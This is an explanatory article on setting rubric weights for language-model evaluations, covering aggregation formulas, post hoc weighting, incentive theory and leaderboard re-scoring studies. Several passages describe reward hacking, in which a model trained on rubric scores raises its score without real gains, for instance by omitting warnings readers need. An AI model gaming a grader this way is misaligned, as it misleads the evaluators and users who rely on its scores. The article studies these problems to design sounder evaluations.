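# Fixing the weights of an evaluation rubric before AI models are developed

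## What rubric weights are and how they can be exploited

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI researchers now use them to score language models, the systems behind chatbots, on tasks that have no answer key, such as giving medical advice or writing research reports. Each criterion usually has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts toward the total score. Evaluators can choose the weights before the models are built, during development, or after the models have been scored. Fixing the weights in advance means settling them before development starts, in a way that would expose any later change.

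Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational measurement and sort them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into small statements that a response either satisfies or does not. Weights matter only for analytic and atomic rubrics, because only these produce separate scores to combine.

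### From criteria to a single number

A judge, either a person or a language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that puts each criterion to the judge in a separate query, so that a good impression on one does not influence the verdict on the next. The verdict may be a yes or no, or a level on a scale that the software converts to a value between 0 and 1. Weights are often small whole numbers. In ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, experienced researchers gave each criterion a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

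An aggregation rule then turns the verdicts into one number. The commonest rule is the normalised weighted sum:

total score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here s₁ is the score on criterion 1, between 0 and 1, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and m is the number of criteria. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a perfect response a score of 1, whatever the scale of the weights. If the weights already add up to 1, as in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the division is unnecessary. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research everyday questions, applies the formula within each task and then averages all tasks equally. Averaging this way also affects how much each criterion counts, because a criterion on a short list moves the final average more than an equally weighted criterion on a long one.

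A rubric can also list faults, such as recommending a needless high-risk test, and give them negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on rubric scores as a training signal, subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has two desired points worth 6 and 3 and one fault worth −4. A response that makes both points and commits the fault scores (6 + 3 − 4) ÷ 9, or 0.56. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for avoiding the fault and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The same response then scores 9 ÷ 13, or 0.69. An empty response scores 0 under the first method but 4 ÷ 13, or 0.31, under the second, because it avoids the fault.

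Within a single rubric, the two formulas rank responses in the same order, apart from ties at the cut-off, but they can produce different rankings when an evaluator averages over tasks with different amounts of penalty weight. The cut-off also means that a response already at 0 can add more faults without lowering its score. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) avoids this by keeping negative totals.

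Other aggregation rules don't simply add up the weighted scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates weighting, which rescales each criterion's contribution, from aggregation, which determines how the scores are transformed and combined, for instance by counting only those above a threshold. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) contrasts the weighted sum with "implicit aggregation", in which a language-model judge reads all the criteria, with labels for their importance, and returns one overall score. The weights then guide the judge but don't fix how much each criterion counts, so nobody can check the score by recalculating it.

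### Two models and two weightings

Suppose an evaluator, the person or body that designs the rubric and reports the scores, compares two models on three criteria.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Brevity | Total with weights 0.6/0.3/0.1 | Total with weights 0.5/0.4/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.770 | 0.740 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

With the first set of weights, A wins by 0.005. Its 0.15 lead in accuracy is worth 0.09 after weighting, while B's leads in safety and brevity are worth 0.075 and 0.01. If 0.1 of the weight moves from accuracy to safety, B wins by 0.035, although neither model has changed. With the brevity weight held at 0.1, B wins whenever the accuracy weight is below 0.5875.

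The evaluator cannot tell from the scores which side of 0.5875 is right. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for people who build country rankings out of many statistics, calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. Equal weights do not avoid this judgement. With three equally weighted criteria, B wins by 0.733 to 0.667, but if the evaluator splits accuracy into three similar criteria and weights all five equally, A wins by 0.76 to 0.74. The OECD calls this double counting, and it means that the choice of criteria partly determines the weighting.

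*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) proves that the weights in a weighted sum can only be exchange rates between criteria, although people who set weights usually think of them as degrees of importance. The proof works out how much one criterion must rise to offset a one-unit loss on another. The answer is the ratio of the two weights, whatever the level of performance. If the weights are 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for brevity, a gain of 0.02 in safety or 0.06 in brevity offsets a loss of 0.01 in accuracy, even for a model whose accuracy is already poor.

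Exchange rates between criteria depend on the units of the scores, so rescaling the scores changes them. Suppose the evaluator keeps the weights 0.6/0.3/0.1 but first divides each score by the best score that either model achieved on that criterion, a normalisation that Munda and Nardo discuss. A's total becomes 0.895 and B's becomes 0.900, so B wins with the same weights that had favoured A. Missing verdicts can also change the effective weights. When the judge cannot assess a criterion, one option in *Autorubric* is to leave it out of both the numerator and the denominator, which spreads its weight over the remaining criteria. A promise to keep the weights fixed therefore constrains an evaluator only loosely unless it also covers the list of criteria, the scaling, the handling of missing verdicts and the aggregation rule.

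### Two dangers

An evaluator who has seen the scores in the table before settling the weights can pick the winner and justify the weights afterwards, since both weightings are easy to defend. Choosing or changing weights after seeing some of the results they will apply to is called post hoc weighting. The OECD warns that composite scores can be misused to support a desired policy, but post hoc weighting can also happen in good faith. An evaluator who expected B to win may see A's narrow victory, conclude that the rubric undervalues safety, and raise its weight. The same evaluator would have left the weights alone if B had won. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, Verma (2026) calls choosing a flattering metric after the fact "a reward hack you run on yourself", and points out that it leaves no trace because every number in the report is true.

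Choosing weights after seeing the results is closely related to what statisticians call HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) illustrates the problem with a test that has a 5 per cent false-positive rate. If it is run on twenty subsets of the data, one "significant" finding should turn up by chance. Post hoc weighting doesn't depend on chance, because whenever each of two models beats the other on at least one criterion, weights can be chosen to put either one first. The ranking is safe only if one model does at least as well on every criterion and better on some, since no set of positive weights can then put it second. How often a small change in weights would alter the result of a real contest is an empirical question, though Pavão, in *How to judge a competition*, a guide to machine-learning contests, describes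 final rankings as usually very sensitive to the choice of metric.

The developer, the person or body that builds the model, can exploit the weights in a different way by learning them early. Suppose B's developer learns during development that they will be 0.6/0.3/0.1. Improving accuracy or safety might take months, while shortening answers might take one added instruction. Raising brevity from 0.60 to 0.70 lifts B's total to 0.775, enough to beat A with no gain in accuracy or safety. A's developer could go further, raising brevity from 0.50 to 0.90 while letting safety fall from 0.60 to 0.50. A's total would rise to 0.780 even though the model would be less safe. Under 0.5/0.4/0.1, the same swap would have left the total unchanged, so knowing the exact weights can help a developer who already knows that brevity counts.

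*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that each criterion in a weighted sum earns points set by its weight, however hard it is to satisfy. In a medical rubric, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may lack, while the reminder takes almost no effort. Anyone maximising the total has no reason to prefer the decision, and when developers train models directly on rubric scores, an algorithm does the maximising. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective and does not claim to prove where training will end up. It identifies an incentive, but separate evidence is needed to show how strongly developers or training algorithms respond to it.

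A developer can make a real improvement by responding to the weights, as B's developer has if users want shorter answers. The change becomes optimisation against the grader when the score rises without a matching gain in the quality it should measure, for example because the model now leaves out warnings that its readers needed. When an AI system does this itself, in training or during a task, researchers call it reward hacking.

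The usual summary is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In AI training, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score goes along with real quality at first, but superficial features later dominate it. A contest metric is subject to the same pressure because, in Pavão's words, it "produces the value that everybody is trying to optimize".

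### The order of dates

Which danger applies depends on the order of five dates: when the evaluator chooses the weights, when the evaluator commits to them, when developers learn them, when development begins, and when the evaluator first sees results.

An evaluator commits to rubric weights by putting them in a dated record that somebody else can check, such as a copy lodged with a third party. Weights in a private notebook have been chosen but not committed to, because their owner can quietly revise them. Commitment doesn't require disclosure, since the third party can hold the copy under seal. Weights that an evaluator fixes today for next year's models are still post hoc for any model that the evaluator has already scored, even in a pilot run.

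| Arrangement | Order of dates | Post hoc weighting by the evaluator | Tuning to the weights by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and published | Choose, commit, disclose, develop, see results | Closed, because any change shows | Open |
| Fixed and sealed | Choose, commit, develop, see results, disclose | Closed, if outsiders can check the sealed copy | Narrowed |
| Chosen afterwards | Develop, see results, choose, disclose | Open | Closed for the exact weights, but developers can guess |

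Publishing the weights lets developers know what the evaluator values while they can still act on it. If the criteria measure quality well, this is a benefit, and it is the point of having a rubric. The risk comes from criteria that developers can satisfy with little effort and no real improvement, because they can see exactly how much each of those is worth.

Sealing the weights hides how much each criterion counts relative to the others, so A's developer could not have known whether giving up safety for brevity would raise the total score. But if the criteria are public, B's developer would shorten the answers anyway, because an improvement on one criterion that lowers no other raises the total under any set of positive weights. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a similar choice over test data. Test sets should be kept locked away according to statistical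 theory, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. The essay accepts that this encouraged gaming but still credits public benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, which is some reason not to assume that openness must ruin a measure.

Sealed weights may also stay secret for only one round. If the evaluator publishes the criterion scores and totals of A and B, developers can work out all three weights from those figures and the fact that the weights add up to 1. Rao and Callison-Burch did something similar with a dataset of graded chemistry answers that didn't include the weights, using regression to estimate them from the marks. To keep the weights secret from later developers, an evaluator has to withhold some of the scores or change the weights between rounds.

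Choosing the weights after the models are developed denies developers a precise target, but they can still guess what the evaluator will favour and, once the scores are out, lobby for the weights that suit them. This arrangement is weakest when a company scores its own model, because the company has an interest in the result and can set the weights as it likes. Such a company cannot easily use sealed weights unless it separates the people who set them from the people who build the model, or asks an outsider to set them.

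## What incentive theory predicts about fixed, published and hidden weights

Economists have long analysed the developer's side of this problem in employment contracts. In their models, a principal, such as an employer, sets the terms of pay, and an agent, such as an employee, decides what to work on. An evaluator who publishes weights resembles the principal, and a developer who wants a high score resembles the agent. The match is imperfect because evaluators pay no wages, but these economic models make definite predictions about when it helps to fix weights early, publish them or hide them.

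### How effort follows the weights

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) is the standard treatment. In its model, an agent has several tasks and earns a fixed sum plus a weighted sum of measured performance. On each task that receives any effort, the agent works until the cost of the next unit of effort equals the task's weight.

In the earlier example, leaving safety aside, accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and brevity a weight of 0.1. Assume that once a developer has raised accuracy by a, the next unit costs 12a, and that once it has raised brevity by b, the next unit costs 0.5b, with costs in the same units as the score. The developer stops improving each one when the next unit would cost as much as it adds to the score, which is at a = 0.6 ÷ 12 = 0.05 and b = 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20. Brevity improves four times as much as accuracy, even though it has a sixth of the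 weight. To get equal improvements, the evaluator would have to weight accuracy 24 times as heavily as brevity, which may be far from their relative importance to users. Weights that describe what matters may therefore not direct effort well, and to choose weights that do, an evaluator needs to know the developer's costs.

The distortion grows when the tasks compete for the same staff. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and brevity 0.1, and a day's work adds either 0.001 to accuracy or 0.01 to brevity. That day adds 0.0006 to the total score if spent on accuracy and 0.001 if spent on brevity, so staff spend every day on brevity. If the evaluator halves the brevity weight to 0.05, they spend every day on accuracy. In practice, returns diminish and the switch is less abrupt, but a small change in weights can still move a lot of effort when two criteria offer similar returns.

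Holmstrom and Milgrom's best-known result concerns work that nobody can measure. It is easy to check whether a home renovation contractor is punctual, but not whether the contractor is careful and helpful. If the unmeasured work is essential and both kinds of work draw on the same attention, the best linear contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the same logic in the objection that teachers paid by test scores would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The result assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus.

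For a rubric, this means that no choice of weights makes up for a missing vital criterion. The contract's remedy is to weaken all the incentives at once. An evaluator can't do that by shrinking the weights, because dividing by their sum restores the old total. The evaluator would have to lower the stakes another way, perhaps by reporting broad bands instead of a ranking.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask model to AI alignment, where it calls the structure of the performance metric "uniquely transparent". A developer with a published rubric can calculate the value of each criterion exactly, whereas an employee may have only a vague idea of how a manager weighs punctuality against care.

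### Re-fitting the weight or committing to a lower one

So far the principal has wanted the right work done, but an evaluator may want only an accurate estimate of quality. Gaming then does harm by making the scores less informative. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies this problem with examples such as search engines, which rank websites whose owners can alter their pages to rank higher.

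In their model each agent has a true quality, η, and a gaming ability, γ. The evaluator observes neither. It observes a single measurement, x, and estimates quality as βx, where β is the weight it places on the measurement. The agent knows β before acting. If each unit of x earns the agent β, and inflating x by an amount d costs d² ÷ 2γ, the agent does best to inflate by βγ. The evaluator therefore observes

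x = η + βγ

(The general model multiplies βγ by a number for how easily agents can manipulate the data, which is 1 here.) Let η and γ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The zero means are only a convenience, since the evaluator could subtract any average inflation that it expected. The estimate is then βη + β²γ, and its mean squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving true quality too little weight, and the second is the error from letting gaming affect the estimate. The table shows the results in this case for several policies, including two in which agents are mistaken about the weight.

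| Policy | Weight agents expect | Weight the evaluator uses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the measurement | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive weight | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Repeated re-fitting | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commitment that agents believe | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Broken commitment | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Secretly lowered weight | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

A naive evaluator gathers data before agents have a reason to game, finds that x equals η, and sets the weight to 1. Once agents respond to that weight, the evaluator's estimates are no better than assigning everyone the average.

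A more alert evaluator notices the change and refits the weight. When agents have manipulated the data in response to a weight of β, the best weight is 1 ÷ (1 + β²). Starting from 1, repeated refitting gives 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and the sequence settles at about 0.68. The evaluator then has no reason to change the weight again, because it is the best one for the data that agents produce in response to it.

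Yet the evaluator can do better by committing to 0.59. Because 0.68 already suits the data, lowering the weight slightly barely reduces accuracy by itself, and the weaker incentive reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. In this case the cleaner data lower the error by about 0.06, and a weight too low for those data adds back about 0.03.

Once the agents have acted, the best weight for the data is 0.74, and switching to it would cut the error to 0.26. A competent statistician with no favourite among the agents would recommend the switch. This is the most defensible kind of post hoc weighting, but it still does harm, because agents who expect the switch will ignore the promise of 0.59 and the evaluator will end up back at 0.68.

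Commitment works here only if agents know about the lower weight and believe that it will last. If they expect 0.68 and the evaluator secretly uses 0.59, they game as much as before and the error rises to 0.33, slightly higher than with re-fitting. So on this model the evaluator should publish the weight, because sealing it would preserve proof of the commitment but not discourage gaming.

Fixing a weight early does not by itself protect the evaluator. An evaluator who commits to the naive weight of 1 does far worse than one who keeps re-fitting. In this example, a commitment that agents believe beats re-fitting only if the weight lies between about 0.49 and 0.68, so the evaluator needs a reasonably accurate forecast of how much gaming to expect. Most of the improvement on the naive policy comes from taking account of gaming, which lowers the error from 1.00 to 0.32. Commitment lowers it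 by only another 0.03. The gain from commitment can be much larger when the agents with the lowest true quality are also the keenest to game. Frankel and Kartik give an extreme case in which re-fitting does barely better than ignoring the data, while commitment comes close to a perfect estimate.

Several of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI developers. The model assumes that agents differ in their ability to game a criterion, and gaming destroys information only because of this difference. If every developer could inflate a criterion by the same amount, the evaluator could subtract that amount and recover true quality. The model also assumes that agents respond to the weights only by gaming them. If developers instead make answers safer because safety carries weight, an evaluator who values the improvement may do better to raise that weight than to lower it.

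It can also reverse if gaming ability is worth measuring. Skill at tuning a model to a written specification may indicate how well a developer would meet a customer's requirements. In the example above, the evaluator should set a weight higher than the re-fitted one once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the evaluator wants to predict.

Commitment also requires market power. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to its competitors, so they expect a competitive market to settle on the re-fitted weight. An AI evaluator with many rivals may face the same problem, since users can switch to whichever leaderboard appears to make the best use of the latest scores.

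The result has limited application to rubrics because β is how strongly an estimate responds to a score, whereas a rubric weight is a share of a total. If an evaluator ranks models on one criterion, multiplying every score by 0.59 does not change the ranking, so a developer who cares only about rank has the same incentive to game. The model applies more directly to a regulator or customer deciding how far to act on a score. For a rubric whose weights must add up to 1, the relevant choice is how far to lower one criterion's weight relative to the others.

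### Lowering some weights and raising others

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) models scoring on several criteria. An intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, combines the measurements into one score. A user, such as a bank, sees only the score and decides how to act on it. The agents being scored can inflate each measurement, and only they know how hard that is for them. To discourage gaming, the most accurate scoring rule gives some measurements less weight than a statistician would choose after the fact. It gives others more weight so that the score stays correct on average.

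Ball shows that how far to mark down a measurement depends on how much agents differ in their ability to inflate it, not on how easy it is to inflate. Users can allow for inflation that everyone manages equally, but they can't tell a good agent from a middling one who is unusually good at gaming. The rule also marks down precise measurements more than noisy ones, relative to their after-the-fact weights. A precise measurement still gets a larger weight than a noisy one that agents can game to the same extent.

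An example calculated from Ball's equations shows the size of the adjustment. Suppose two criteria track quality equally well, with quality and both measurement errors having variance 1, but gaming ability varies twice as much between agents on the second criterion as on the first. Each criterion would get a weight of one third if there were no gaming, but with gaming the best committed score uses weights of 0.350 and 0.273. A user who could re-fit the weights after seeing both criterion scores would prefer 0.335 and 0.289, so the committed rule overweights the first criterion and underweights the second.

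The benefit is very small in this case. The mean squared error is 0.3765, against 0.3770 when users see both criterion scores and fit their own weights. If the user could also commit, the weights would fall to 0.332 and 0.262 and the error to 0.3747. Gaming raises the error from 0.333 to 0.377, so commitment recovers about a twentieth of the loss at best. The weights would presumably matter more if the criteria differed more. Ball cites a field experiment in Kenya in which a rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one that ignored it.

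The scoring rule works partly because users see only the total. They can't work out what each criterion contributed, so they can't undo the adjustment. If an AI evaluator publishes every criterion score, users can apply their own weights, and developers will respond to the weights they expect users to apply. Publishing the scores has advantages, such as letting outsiders check the total, but it weakens the evaluator's commitment to its own weights.

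Both papers mainly cover weighted sums. Other rules can typically do better, as Frankel and Kartik (2020) acknowledge in slides for their paper, but weighted sums are simpler and easier to verify and commit to.

### Choosing between weightings at random

An evaluator might hide the weights if agents would exploit them. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which parts of a subject an examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite Bentham and a more recent example, the *U.S. News* ranking of American law schools. *U.S. News* published its weights, including 20 per cent for placing graduates in jobs, and some schools created make-work jobs for their own graduates.

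Ederer and colleagues model a principal who wants an agent to balance effort between two tasks. Half the agents find the first task easier and half the second, and only the agent knows which. To get an agent to work on the task he finds harder, a published linear contract has to pay more for that task. But agents who find that task easier will choose the same contract and work only on that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

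Alternatively, the principal can commit in advance to tossing a coin to choose between two weightings, each favouring a different task. The agent knows both weightings but must act before the toss. An agent who dislikes risk will spread effort over the two tasks, because specialising in one would reduce the agent's pay if the toss favoured the other.

How well this works depends on how much the agent dislikes risk. Suppose effort on one task is 20 per cent more burdensome to the agent than effort on the other, and each possible outcome pays a rate of 1 for one task and nothing for the other. The paper's formulas then give 0.23 units of effort on the easier task and 0.19 on the harder one for an agent with a risk-aversion coefficient of 4. With a coefficient of 1, the efforts are 0.31 and 0.12. Below about 0.4, the agent abandons the harder task, as it would under equal published weights.

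Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss beats every published linear scheme in three limiting cases, provided the principal values balance highly enough. In the first, agents only slightly prefer one task to the other. In the second, agents are very risk-averse and the performance measures are accurate. In the third, measurement errors are either small or nearly the same on both tasks, so the principal loses little by not spreading the reward across the two measures.

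The coin toss loses to a published scheme under any of the following conditions:

- the principal knows which task the agent finds cheaper, or the agent finds them equally cheap;
- the agent's aversion to risk is too weak to produce effort on both tasks;
- the principal's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for the cheaper task.

In each case the agent wants extra pay for bearing the risk, and the improvement in effort, if there is any, isn't worth the expense.

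The comparison covers only linear schemes. If the principal could use any formula, some published non-linear contract would do better than the coin toss, though Ederer and colleagues argue that it would be complicated to describe and hard to understand. A non-linear rule for a rubric might be simpler. For example, a published rule that sets the total to the lower of two criterion scores gives developers a reason to work on both, even without secrecy or risk aversion. However, one unreliable criterion could then decide the result.

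The principal does at least as well by waiting to see performance and then choosing between the two weightings as by committing in advance. The more the agent concentrates on one task, the less likely the principal is to choose the weighting that rewards it, which gives the agent a further reason to balance its effort. But the principal can choose only between two weightings that the agent already knows, and because the principal pays the agent, it gains by choosing whichever one pays less for lopsided work. An evaluator who favours one model lacks this incentive, and with unlimited freedom over the weights could do much more than choose between two announced options.

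### Why random weights reduce to their average

The coin toss relies on agents who dislike risk. Suppose an evaluator will toss a coin between weights of 0.6/0.3/0.1 and 0.4/0.5/0.1 for accuracy, safety and brevity. Model A from the earlier example would score 0.77 or 0.71, an average of 0.74. Model B would score 0.765 or 0.785, an average of 0.775. These are exactly the totals that the two models get from fixed weights of 0.5/0.4/0.1, the average of the two weightings. The same holds for any model, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the sum with each weight replaced by its expected value:

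E[w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ] = E[w₁]s₁ + … + E[wₘ]sₘ

A developer who maximises the expected score will therefore build the same model for the coin toss as for the published average. Ball argues more generally that agents who care only about the expected result respond only to the expected weights, so randomness adds error to the estimates without discouraging any gaming.

Reinforcement learning, the usual method of training a model on rubric scores, adjusts the model to raise its average reward over many attempts. If the developer draws new weights for each attempt and adds up the weighted scores linearly, the algorithm in effect trains the model on the average weights, with some extra noise. Randomly dropping criteria during training has the same effect, as long as the total stays linear.

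*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the reward as a contract and the language model as the agent, and adds an entropy term that favours varied outputs. This term changes which outputs are best and may prevent the all-or-nothing switches in the two-task example. It doesn't fix the problem with random weights, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

The equivalence fails when the total isn't linear. A cut-off at zero, which some rubrics use for penalties, can make the average of two scores differ from the score under average weights. The equivalence also fails when a developer cares more about winning than about the score. Under the coin toss above, A wins by 0.005 with one weighting and loses by 0.075 with the other. A small gain in accuracy would protect A's narrow win under the first weighting, but a small gain in safety would not prevent its loss under the second.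 A developer who wants only to come first might therefore specialise further, even though the randomness was meant to discourage specialisation.

Sealed weights are similar to random ones, because the developer doesn't know what each weight will be. A developer who maximises expected score will act on its best guess of each weight, which can make matters worse. The earlier swap of 0.10 of safety for 0.40 of brevity gains A's developer only 0.01 under the true weights. A developer who knew nothing and assumed three equal weights would expect to gain 0.10, and would be more eager to make the swap. When a low weight is published, developers at least know that the criterion isn't worth much effort.

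Ball leaves open whether hiding the scoring rule makes scores more accurate. Hiding it could help if this reduced every agent's return from gaming equally. It could hurt if agents formed different beliefs about the rule, because they would then game to different extents and the scores would be harder to interpret. Developers that employ former evaluators, or have more past results to study, might well guess the rule better than others.

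### Which assumptions carry over to AI

The developer in these models can represent either a company that plans its work around an evaluation or the training algorithm the company runs, and the models' assumptions fit these two cases differently.

| Assumption in the models | Company | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent responds to announced weights | Fits, if the evaluator publishes them | Doesn't fit: only the weights used in training matter |
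| Belief in a commitment changes behaviour | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Some criteria are cheaper to raise | Fits, in staff time and computing | Fits, in the amount of training needed |
| The evaluator doesn't know those costs | Usually fits | Usually fits |
| The agent dislikes risk | Uncertain | Doesn't fit, if the algorithm maximises average reward |
| The principal pays the agent for bearing risk | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

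An evaluator's promise to keep its weights fixed affects a training algorithm only through the company that runs it. If the company trains on the published rubric, the algorithm optimises the model for those exact weights, whether or not anyone believes the evaluator will keep them. A developer also cannot hide weights from the algorithm by drawing them at random once and using them throughout training, because the rewards will push the model towards whatever those weights favour. Sealed weights stay hidden only if they are used in a final evaluation and the developer has to train on something else.

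A company's attitude to risk is harder to determine. One with many products may treat a single evaluation as a small gamble and maximise its expected score. A start-up whose funding depends on a respectable result may prefer a balanced model that scores tolerably under any weighting, though another might gamble on finishing first. Ederer and colleagues' coin toss depends on companies preferring the balanced model.

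The case against randomness also changes, because it rests on the extra wages that a principal must pay agents for bearing risk. An AI evaluator pays developers nothing, so it could impose that risk at no direct expense. But its ranking would be noisier, and some developers would decline to submit their models.

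## How far the choice of weights changes a ranking

The scores limit which rankings an evaluator can produce by choosing weights after seeing them. To measure how much the ranking can change, several research groups have kept every model's score on each criterion, recomputed the totals with different weights, and compared the new ranking with the old one. This re-scoring takes little compute because it uses the recorded scores instead of running the models again. In some studies the ranking never changes, while in one a product moves from eighth place to first.

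### Ten thousand weightings of one leaderboard

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, re-scored 4,576 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of language models run by the company Hugging Face. The leaderboard averages six benchmarks with equal weights, including MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions and MMLU-Pro for general knowledge. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Its concentration setting controls how much the weights tend to differ from equal weights. The middle column of the table gives the standard deviation of a single benchmark's weight at each setting. The mean weight is always 0.167.

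| Concentration | Standard deviation of each weight | Draws in which the leader changed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 63 |

At a concentration of 5, most weights fall between 0.10 and 0.23. Few readers would object to weights in that range, yet the leader changed in about a fifth of the draws. At a concentration of 1, every possible set of weights is equally likely, and 23 different models ranked first. An evaluator free to choose any weights could therefore have put any of at least 23 models first, though that is only 0.5 per cent of the field.

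These percentages are for weights drawn at random. An evaluator who wanted a particular model to win would instead search for weights that put it first, and would need only one such set. The choice would not be hard to justify either. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, so anyone who cared about mathematics had a good reason to rank it lower.

First place is only one part of a ranking. To compare whole rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of models to see whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

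τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Eight models make 28 pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one of them, so tau is (27 − 1) ÷ 28, or 0.929.

Tau weights swaps at the top and bottom of a ranking equally, so it can stay high when the leader changes. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard, tau was 0.946 and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader dropped to fourth. A tau of 0.946 means that 2.7 per cent of pairs changed order, or about 280,000 pairs among 4,576 models. The removal also moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places.

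Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. They tried every set of four of the six benchmarks. The best set reproduced the full ranking with a tau of 0.943 and the worst with 0.764. But they give no tau for the random weightings, so these figures can't be compared with the effect of changing the weights. The two choices also overlap, because dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

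*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models can judge how urgently a patient needs care, reports the effects of reweighting and of removing data on the same scale. Giving equal weight to the four levels of urgency produced a tau of 0.818 with the original ranking. Removing one of the five data sources, a set of Reddit posts, produced a tau of 0.758 and moved GPT-5-mini from third to eighth. Removing any of the other four changed the ranking less than reweighting did, with taus of 0.848 to 0.970. On this evidence, the choice of material can affect a ranking more than the weights do, depending on which material the evaluator leaves out.

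### Rankings that barely moved

Rankings changed much less in four other benchmarks from 2026. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) scored nine models on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do. The rubrics average about 150 criteria, which bankers weighted 1, 3, 5 or 10. The team replaced this scale with three others, including a flatter 1/2/4/6 and a steeper 1/9/25/100. They also tripled the weights in each of the rubric's six categories, one category at a time. None of these changes moved any model by more than one place in the ranking.

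*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) has AI agents run a simulated clothing shop. Its score weights business results at 0.7, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) at 0.2 and continuity (not abandoning the shop) at 0.1. The paper also tests weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and business results alone. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts models through online psychology experiments and weights finishing at 0.15, accuracy at 0.35 and reproducing human behavioural patterns at 0.50. One of its three alternative weightings counts only those patterns. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests other weightings of nine measures of how well models use financial data tools.

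| Study | Models | Pairs of models | Most pairs that changed order under any weighting tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | 9 | 36 | 1 |
| Raghuvanshi and colleagues | 7 | 21 | 1 |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | 13 | 78 | 1 |

A weighting more extreme than tripling one category at a time could still change the winner. In the banking benchmark, GPT-5.4 came first overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 led on client readiness and on risk and compliance. An evaluator who put all the weight on client readiness would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first.

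In the psychology benchmark, the four models were 8 to 14 points apart, and every alternative weighting moved each model's score by less than 6 points. The treatment of missing data had a larger effect. Many sessions ended too early to show whether the model had a human-like pattern. When Fernandez and colleagues averaged only the sessions with enough data, a Qwen3 model rose from 26.4 to 48.3 and from fourth place to third. It moved up to second when they also put all the weight on behavioural patterns.

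### Close comparisons and opposed criteria

Even when the order among models is stable, a modest change in weights can decide whether human experts outscore the best model. Eleven people with e-commerce experience ran the same simulated shop and averaged 0.708, just ahead of the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 0.700. The people scored higher on reliability (0.944 to 0.852) but slightly lower on business results (0.599 to 0.614). With the continuity weight held at 0.1, the model overtakes them if the reliability weight falls below about 0.13. The choice of which attempts to count matters more. The human average includes some repeat attempts, and counting only the earliest completed attempt at each task lowers it to 0.656, below the model's score.

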